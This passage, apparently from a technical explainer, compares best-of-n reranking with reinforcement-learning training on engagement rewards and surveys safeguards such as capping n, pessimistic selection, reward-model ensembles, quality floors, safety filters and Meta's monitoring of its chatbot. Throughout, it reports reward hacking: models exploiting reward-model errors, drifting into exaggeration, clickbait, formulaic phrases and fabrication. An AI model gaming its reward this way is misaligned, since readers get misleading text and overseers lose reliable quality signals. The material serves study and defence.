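Rewarding conversions more than tripled the predicted conversion rate but lowered semantic quality by a quarter and diversity by more than half. Adding a reward for semantic quality reversed that loss but kept only about a sixth of the predicted gain in conversions. The quality score in the last row is high partly because the model was rewarded for those same qualities.

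The version that Baidu deployed used the same rewards as the last row, but applied some penalties to individual words. In live use, it raised conversions by 9.19% over an older production model. Baidu's compliance system approved 94% of the deployed version's texts, compared with 73% of the older model's. The system screens for breaches of advertising rules and other risks, so it doesn't fully check accuracy.

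### Training a generator to imitate selection

*Distillation* trains a generator to write, in a single attempt, texts like those best-of-n selects. This avoids generating n candidates for each output, but the n-fold limit is no longer guaranteed.

Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, use reinforcement learning for this. For each text that the generator writes in training, they estimate its percentile by comparing its score with those of several texts from the original generator. A simplified version of what they maximise is

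(n − 1) × average log of the percentile − KL divergence

A larger n puts more weight on high scores and less on staying close to the original.

A test on positive film reviews compared this method with three other ways of training. It produced half of the best combinations of reward and KL divergence, whether reward was measured by average score or by win rate. Actual best-of-n selection did better. Fine-tuning on the outputs it selected, the most obvious form of distillation, gave a poor balance between reward and KL divergence.

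BOND, a training method from Google DeepMind, repeats a small selection step many times. In its practical version, the generator being trained writes one text for each request, and an *anchor*, a running average of the generator's recent versions, writes two. BOND trains the generator to imitate the better of the anchor's texts, and penalises the generator's own text only if it scores below both. Google used the method for several open models, including Gemma 1.1.

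The anchor moves with the generator, so the effect of selection compounds with each round. Ten perfect rounds of best-of-2 would be equivalent to choosing the best of 1,024 candidates, although the system never compares more than a few texts at once. Sessa and colleagues present this as an advantage because nobody has to choose n in advance. But if the reward model is flawed, it also means there is no fixed limit on how common a fault can become.

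Training can also reduce what a company later gains from reranking. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) reports that best-of-n gave worse results at large n after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This is probably because the trained model's candidates are less varied. The paper's solution is to train the model for the best result among several attempts.

### Comparing the two at the same KL divergence

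Researchers often compare selection and training by how much reward each achieves for a given KL divergence. In theory, the two can produce exactly the same text. Ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β produces the exponentially tilted distribution, with β as its temperature. If the reward is the logarithm of the text's percentile u, and β is 1/(n − 1), the tilting factor is

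e^(reward/β) = e^((n−1)·log u) = u^(n−1)

Best-of-n gives the same weighting when scores never tie, so best-of-5 gives the same result as perfect training with this reward and a penalty of one quarter.

The logarithm makes best-of-n better at avoiding low-scoring texts than at finding the very highest-scoring ones. Moving a text from the 10th percentile to the 20th raises this reward by 0.69, but moving it from the 80th to the 90th adds only 0.12. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes best-of-n more resistant to reward hacking than standard training, which rewards the score itself. However, best-of-n doesn't protect against a false text that the reward model ranks near the top.

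Even with the ordinary score as the reward, reranking and training can give similar results. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that they become equivalent for very long texts under strong assumptions about how the generator works, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the theory to generators with memory. Aouad and colleagues found that the best quality each method reached grew with the amount of training data in nearly the same way, but they used an idealised form of reinforcement learning that reweights existing texts without training a generator.

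In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same quality, and to reach the point where quality began to fall. Its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while that of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal scores. True quality was lower under reinforcement learning at first but eventually peaked higher than under best-of-n. In WebGPT, by contrast, best-of-64 did better than reinforcement learning. These results don't show that either method always gives better text.

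A method that gets more reward per nat of KL divergence may be no safer. Amini et al. and Sessa et al. mostly measure reward with the same model that guides selection or training. If that model rewards exaggeration, the more efficient method produces more exaggeration for the same KL divergence.

Two methods with the same KL divergence can also carry very different risks. Best-of-4 has a divergence of 0.64 nats and can increase the frequency of a claim from one text in 10,000 to at most four in 10,000. Training with the same divergence could increase it to more than one in ten, if it changed little else. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare how strongly different methods optimise, because small, well-targeted changes can have large effects on behaviour, while other changes can add to the divergence without affecting quality.

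The comparison also covers only the requests that researchers test. A reranker for subject lines doesn't affect the generator's other writing, but training on subject-line clicks could change how the generator writes product descriptions or answers questions. In the courtroom experiment, fabrication also increased in roles that weren't part of the training.

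## Which safeguards limit the loss of quality?

A company can limit the loss of quality by generating fewer candidates, selecting among them more cautiously, improving the score, filtering the candidates or monitoring the selected texts. Most of these methods make the score more reliable or limit how strongly the system selects on it. The company still needs some measure of quality other than clicks to find out whether readers get worse text.

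### Setting n from quality ratings

Khalaf and colleagues designed HedgeTune to find the hacking threshold, the amount of selection at which average quality peaks. The company scores a sample of candidates with its reward model and also rates them for true quality. HedgeTune converts the scores to percentiles and solves for the number of candidates, n, at which slightly stronger selection would leave average quality unchanged. For soft best-of-n, it finds the temperature at which score percentile and quality are uncorrelated among the texts the system would serve, since a positive correlation would mean that stricter selection could still raise quality.

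Khalaf and colleagues tested soft best-of-n on 60,000 summaries that a small open model wrote for one Reddit post. They altered the scores so that, among the top 5%, a higher score meant a worse summary. With about 50 or more candidates, true quality was about 10% higher under soft best-of-n with the right temperature than under plain best-of-n. In tests with trained reward models, some scores conflicted with quality throughout, and HedgeTune's recommended setting in those cases was no selection at all.

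The rated candidates must include examples of the fault that matters. If 1% of candidates are false hooks, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of containing none. If 0.1% are, the chance is 82%. Without any false hooks in the sample, the ratings would show quality rising with the score, and HedgeTune would recommend more candidates than is safe. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a stronger language model or reward model could supply the ratings. That is cheaper than paying people, but HedgeTune would then miss any fault that the stronger model misses.

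Gui, Shao and colleagues propose a more cautious procedure that splits the rated requests in two and uses one half to check whether the top-scoring candidates are better than average. If they are worse, the company uses that half to set a cap on n, then tests the cap on the other half. A cap that fitted only chance patterns in the first half should fail on the second. In their experiments, the check reliably predicted where a cap would help, and the caps did about as well as soft best-of-n. They also warn against assuming that quality will keep rising beyond the largest n tested.

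### More cautious ways to pick the winner

In plain best-of-n, n sets both how widely the system searches and how strongly it trusts the score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, separate the two with a method called InferenceTimePessimism:

1. Draw a batch of candidates and score them.
2. From these scores, calculate a cutoff. Candidates below it get a weight of zero, and the weight rises in a straight line above it.
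3. Draw a second batch and go through it one candidate at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight. Serve the first one accepted.
4. If the system accepts none, serve one extra candidate without selection.

A setting called β controls the slope of the line. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.02. The cutoff is then 0.8, and the highest-scoring texts become ten times as likely as they were before reranking. No text's likelihood can rise by more than this factor, however many candidates the system draws, whereas best-of-n can make a text up to n times as likely. But the system accepts only one candidate in ten on average, so it would reject all 20 candidates in a second batch of that size about 12% of the time and serve an unselected text instead.

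Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases best-of-n eventually gets worse as n grows, while their pessimistic method never falls below a guaranteed level. If the reward model's typical scoring error shrinks a hundredfold, the guaranteed limit on the loss of quality also shrinks about a hundredfold with their method, but only about 22-fold in the worst case with best-of-n at its ideal n. In tests on school mathematics problems with a reward model called OASST, accuracy rose and then fell under best-of-n, but rose and levelled off under the pessimistic method. The best β depends on the size of the reward model's errors, so a company still needs quality ratings to choose it.

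#### Is plain best-of-n already good enough?

In March 2026, Sriraman and Block replied that the case against best-of-n depends on how one measures success. Huang and colleagues, including Block, had measured average true quality. Sriraman and Block used the win rate, the chance that a selected text is better than an unselected one. They argue that this suits chat and creative writing, where the data usually consist of comparisons and no one observes quality as a number. They prove that best-of-n is optimal by this measure if n is well chosen and the reward model orders most pairs correctly. They add that in the earlier paper's experiments, well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better than the pessimistic method in either quality or computation.

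They also prove that the pessimistic method can do much worse on win rate, partly because it depends on the size of the gaps between scores. If all scores lie between 0.50 and 0.51 and β is 0.02, the best text becomes only 1.25 times as likely as before, even if the reward model ranks every candidate correctly.

Best-of-n can still overoptimise when n is too large, so Sriraman and Block propose a variant that penalises selection for making texts more than M times as likely as before. If M were a strict limit, picking at random from the top 1/M of candidates would give the highest predicted win rate. The table compares this rule with the others for evenly spread scores. The last column assumes that 5% of candidates are false hooks and that the reward model ranks them above all the rest.

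| Rule | Average percentile of the winner | Most that any text's probability can grow | Share of false hooks served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 91st | 10 times | 40% |
| Pessimistic selection, β = 0.02 | 93rd | 10 times | 44% |
| Random pick from the top tenth | 95th | 10 times | 50% |
| Best of 100 | 99th | 100 times | 99% |

The cautious rules stop the share of hooks from growing with the number of candidates, but about half the texts they select are still hooks. All three tenfold rules rely on the order of the scores, so none can protect readers when the worst texts rank first. A company that draws four or five candidates already has a tighter limit than any of these rules and would gain little from adding one.

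Win rate is also a poor measure of rare, serious mistakes. If one text in a hundred makes a defamatory claim, the win rate falls by at most one percentage point, however much damage that text does. Average quality is a better measure of such risks, provided the ratings reflect how bad the worst texts are.

#### Adjusting the caution for each request

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the selection rule to each request. The method estimates how closely the highest candidate scores cluster near the maximum possible score. If few candidates come near the maximum, it selects almost as strictly as soft best-of-n. If many do, it moves towards the straight-line weights of pessimistic selection, because in theory strict selection is then more likely to pick an overrated text.

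The choice of rule can make a large difference. Under the strict rule, at a typical temperature of 0.1, a text that scores 0.9 is 20 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0.6. Under the cautious rule, it is 1.4 times as likely, and halfway between the two rules, it is 1.9 times as likely.

Hsu and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with three generators, four reward models and up to 1,024 candidates. It was more accurate than pessimistic selection and avoided the decline that best-of-n showed as the number of candidates grew. It needs no quality ratings while it runs, which makes it cheap to use, but it therefore doesn't measure whether the high-scoring texts are good. If a reward model gives its few highest scores to false hooks, the method may select strictly for those texts. Hsu and colleagues also warn that the estimate is noisy with fewer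 than 50 candidates. With four candidates, the estimate would depend on only the top three scores.

### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, one may overrate a text that the others do not. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this on summaries and chat replies. They pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each version, for a total of 25 for each task and model size.

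The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. The largest ones, for example, picked the better Reddit summary 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points between models. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 candidates, they chose different ones more than half the time. Similar accuracy on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that reward models will agree on the extreme candidates that selection favours.

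Combining five reward models into an *ensemble* gave better results than using one. Ensembles of models from different pretraining runs did better than ensembles of models that differed only in their later training. An ensemble adds a modest amount of computation to reranking, because scoring the candidates takes far less computation than writing them.

How a system combines scores affects which text it selects. Suppose three reward models give one subject line scores of 2.0, 0.1 and 0.2, and another 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. The first has the higher average, but the second has the higher median and also wins if the system subtracts a penalty for disagreement between the models. The median and the penalty both limit the effect of one model's unusually high score. They work only if the models use the same scale, and Bradley-Terry training does not ensure this because it allows any constant to be added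 to a model's scores for a request. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore trained their models to keep the scores in each pair close to zero on average.

#### Errors that all the models share

Averaging removes the part of the error that differs between models and leaves the part they share. With k models whose errors have the same variance and a correlation of ρ with each other,

variance of the average error = variance of one model's error × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

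If the models' errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, averaging the scores of five models reduces the error variance by 40%, and adding more models can't reduce it by more than half. If quality and a single model's error have equal variance, half of the winning output's lead in score reflects better quality. With five such models, that share rises to 62.5%, and more models can't raise it above 67%.

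*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement between models reveals only the errors they do not share. If five models all overrate exaggeration, they will agree, so a penalty for disagreement will not lower the exaggerated text's score. Eisenstein and colleagues found such shared errors in models they trained on ensemble scores with reinforcement learning. Summaries became too short when rewarded for factual accuracy and too long when rewarded for general quality, and chat replies overused formulaic layouts.

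*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure in another training experiment, where several language models judged answers to school mathematics problems. The accuracy of the answers improved at first, then fell while the judges' combined score kept rising. Reranking is less prone to this problem, but it can still pick a text that all the judges overrate.

If a company reranks by clicks, the largest error shared by the reward models in an ensemble probably comes from the labels. If readers click on exaggerated headlines, every model trained on those clicks can learn to favour exaggeration. The ensemble would then predict clicks more reliably and might pick exaggerated headlines more consistently.

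### Adding quality to the objective

A company can score accuracy or tone separately and use that score when choosing among candidate outputs. A *weighted sum* multiplies each score by its importance and adds the results. With a *floor*, the company rejects any candidate that scores below a minimum and ranks the rest by predicted clicks. For example, the weighted sum could be the predicted click rate in percentage points plus five times the accuracy score, and the floor could be an accuracy of 0.9.

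| Headline | Predicted click rate | Accuracy | Weighted sum | Above the floor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 0.60 | 9.00 | No |
| B | 4% | 0.95 | 8.75 | Yes |
| C | 3% | 0.99 | 7.95 | Yes |

The weighted sum picks A and the floor picks B. Giving accuracy a weight of 6 would also make B win, but in a weighted sum a high enough predicted click rate can always make up for inaccuracy. At a weight of 10, B scores 13.5, but a headline with a predicted click rate of 12% and an accuracy of 0.3 would score 15. Drawing more candidates makes such a headline more likely. Meta's experiment with heart reactions used a weighted sum, and the average helpfulness score fell even though helpfulness had the largest weight.

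A minimum quality score rules out any candidate below it, however many clicks that candidate would get, so it suits requirements such as not inventing facts. But it gives no credit for exceeding the minimum, so a headline that barely passes beats a much more accurate one that would get slightly fewer clicks. A company also needs a fallback for requests where every candidate fails. Nextdoor, for example, could use the opening words of the post. A weighted sum of scores suits qualities such as warmth or brevity better, because a company may accept a little less of one for more of another.

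#### Engagement and polarisation in the news

Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, used a weighted sum to train a generator that rewrites news articles. They started from 13,508 *New York Times* articles, which GPT-4o-mini rated for engagement and political slant. People rated about 1,000 of them as a check. More engaging articles tended to be more slanted, even among articles on similar topics. When they asked GPT-4o-mini to make articles more engaging, the slant also increased, especially in the articles whose engagement rose most.

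Two versions of Llama-3-8B were trained with direct preference optimisation. The version trained only for engagement wrote more engaging and more slanted articles. The version also trained with a weighted reward for limiting slant made articles more engaging without a significant increase in slant. It did this mainly by adjusting features that affect slant more than engagement, such as provocative language and the balance of perspectives. Greater weight on limiting slant reduced both slant and engagement, so the publisher still had to decide how much engagement to give up.

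The study suggests that a second objective can prevent much of a side effect when some features of the text affect one goal more than the other. A reranker could use the same two scores, but it could only choose among texts its generator already writes. The engagement figures are ratings of how appealing the articles seem, so they don't measure how many people would read them.

#### Steering headlines away from clickbait

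*LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* uses the FUDGE method to steer headline generation word by word with two guide models. One raises the chance of words that make a headline engaging, and the other lowers the chance of words that lead towards clickbait. An editor can change the strength of either guide without retraining anything.

The method treats clickbait as an excess of techniques that journalists use legitimately. A headline can reasonably leave out some details, for example, but it becomes clickbait when it withholds the main fact to force a click. To create training examples, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini exaggerate neutral Reuters headlines using specified techniques. "The White House budget chief expects delay in hitting debt limit" became "The White House budget chief reveals shocking delay in debt limit".

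The clickbait guide learns from every unfinished version of each headline. Both headlines in this example start with the same five words, so the guide can't tell them apart until the sixth. A reranker could apply the same kind of guide to finished headlines, where it would have more text to judge. In either case, the guide learns to recognise clickbait as GPT-4o-mini writes it, so it may miss a calmly worded headline that makes a false claim.

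### Filtering before ranking

In practice, the filter that enforces the minimum standard is often another model, and it sometimes passes bad texts. Ranking can then make these mistakes more common among the texts served. When Wachi and colleagues tested prompts meant to elicit harmful replies, ranking raised the share of unsafe texts from 9.1% to 13.4%.

With 256 candidates, 1.6% of the served replies were unsafe because no safe reply had passed the filter. Another 11.7% were unsafe because an unsafe reply outscored an available safe one. Replacing the reward model reduced the second figure to 5.3% and left the first unchanged. The researchers found the same pattern with a different filter, though the overall increase was smaller.

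In a simple simulation, 1% of candidates were unsafe texts that passed the filter, 39% were safe texts that passed, and the filter rejected the rest. The reward model's errors were five times as large for the unsafe texts. When the system served the highest-scoring text that passed, the share of unsafe texts served rose from about 2% with one candidate to almost 100% with 8,192. The share stayed near its starting level when the system instead picked at random from the texts that passed.

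Wachi and colleagues also combined the filter with a form of pessimistic selection. When the original reward model tended to favour unsafe replies, this kept their share closer to what random selection would give. With the replacement reward model, however, pessimistic selection returned unsafe replies 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for plain ranking. The replacement model tended to rank safe replies above unsafe ones, so weakening its influence increased the share of unsafe replies.

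A company should therefore test the filter and the reward model together, because the filter's accuracy alone will not show how often the reward model scores bad texts highest among those that pass. To measure this, the company can collect requests for which both good and bad texts pass the filter, have people label the texts, and count the requests where a bad text gets the top score.

### Monitoring the texts that win

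After version 12 of its character chatbot failed, Meta limited how much each new version could improve on the last, as scored by the reward model. Nie and colleagues recommend that the reward model score the new version's reply above the old one's on less than 65% of prompts, and ideally on about 60%. The limit is based on a handful of releases, so it is more useful as a reason to investigate than as a firm boundary.

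The rule does not carry over directly to reranking. The higher-scoring of two candidates should outscore a new, unselected one 67% of the time, and the highest-scoring of four 80% of the time, whether or not the text has improved. A company that reranks therefore needs a second reward model that it does not use to choose outputs.

Meta compared win rates on prompts from users with those on prompts from internal testers, and treated a large gap as a warning. A similar check for a reranker is to score its winners with a second reward model trained on different data. If scores from the ranking model keep rising with the number of candidates while scores from the second model stall, selection is probably exploiting the ranking model's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models from the same pretraining run overrated outputs selected by one another, so the second model should come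 from a different run. If both models were trained on clicks, the comparison will still miss texts that get clicks by misleading people.

#### Length, emojis and stock phrases

Meta also tracks simple features of the text, including length, layout, emojis and phrases such as "I feel like". It compares how common each feature is in preferred and rejected replies, and in the replies it selects for training and those it discards. If a feature is much more common in the preferred or selected replies, the reward model may be rewarding the feature itself.

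Comparing how often phrases appear in selected and rejected texts can reveal formulaic writing early. This check is particularly easy for a reranker, because the generator has already written the rejected candidates for the same requests, so any consistent difference between the two groups comes from selection. To have a good chance of detecting a phrase that rises from 3% of rejected texts to 6% of selected ones, a company needs about 750 of each. The check won't catch false claims written in plain language.

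Nie and colleagues removed training pairs in which the two replies differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would be less likely to score replies by these features. At one stage, "OMG" appeared in 4.1% of replies and "mind blown" in 3.2%. A program that removed or reduced such phrases in the training data cut repetitive phrases in live traffic by 60%. The reward model also favoured English replies to users writing in Hindi. After Meta added examples to correct this and retrained the chatbot, replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5% on a set of difficult prompts.

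#### When to retrain the reward model

A reward model can become outdated as users, topics and the generator change. Meta's did within weeks, but adding each new batch of comparisons to the training data raised its accuracy again, with little loss on older batches. A company can detect a drop in accuracy by testing the reward model on each new batch before training on it.

The test needs reliable labels. In one of Meta's experiments, a reward model's measured accuracy stayed at 59.0% after training when the test used one annotator's opinion per pair, but rose from 66.8% to 70.9% on pairs where three annotators agreed. Noisy labels can also hide a decline. When testing outputs for accuracy or safety, a few hundred carefully checked pairs may be more useful than thousands of quick judgements.

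Reranking also makes it harder to retrain the reward model, because users see only the selected texts. A new reward model trained only on their reactions would get little information about the kinds of text that the current one rejects. Showing a randomly chosen candidate to a small share of users would fill this gap and provide the unselected texts needed to forecast the effect of a different n. Those users would get the generator's ordinary text, so the main drawback would be losing the clicks or replies that selection would have gained.
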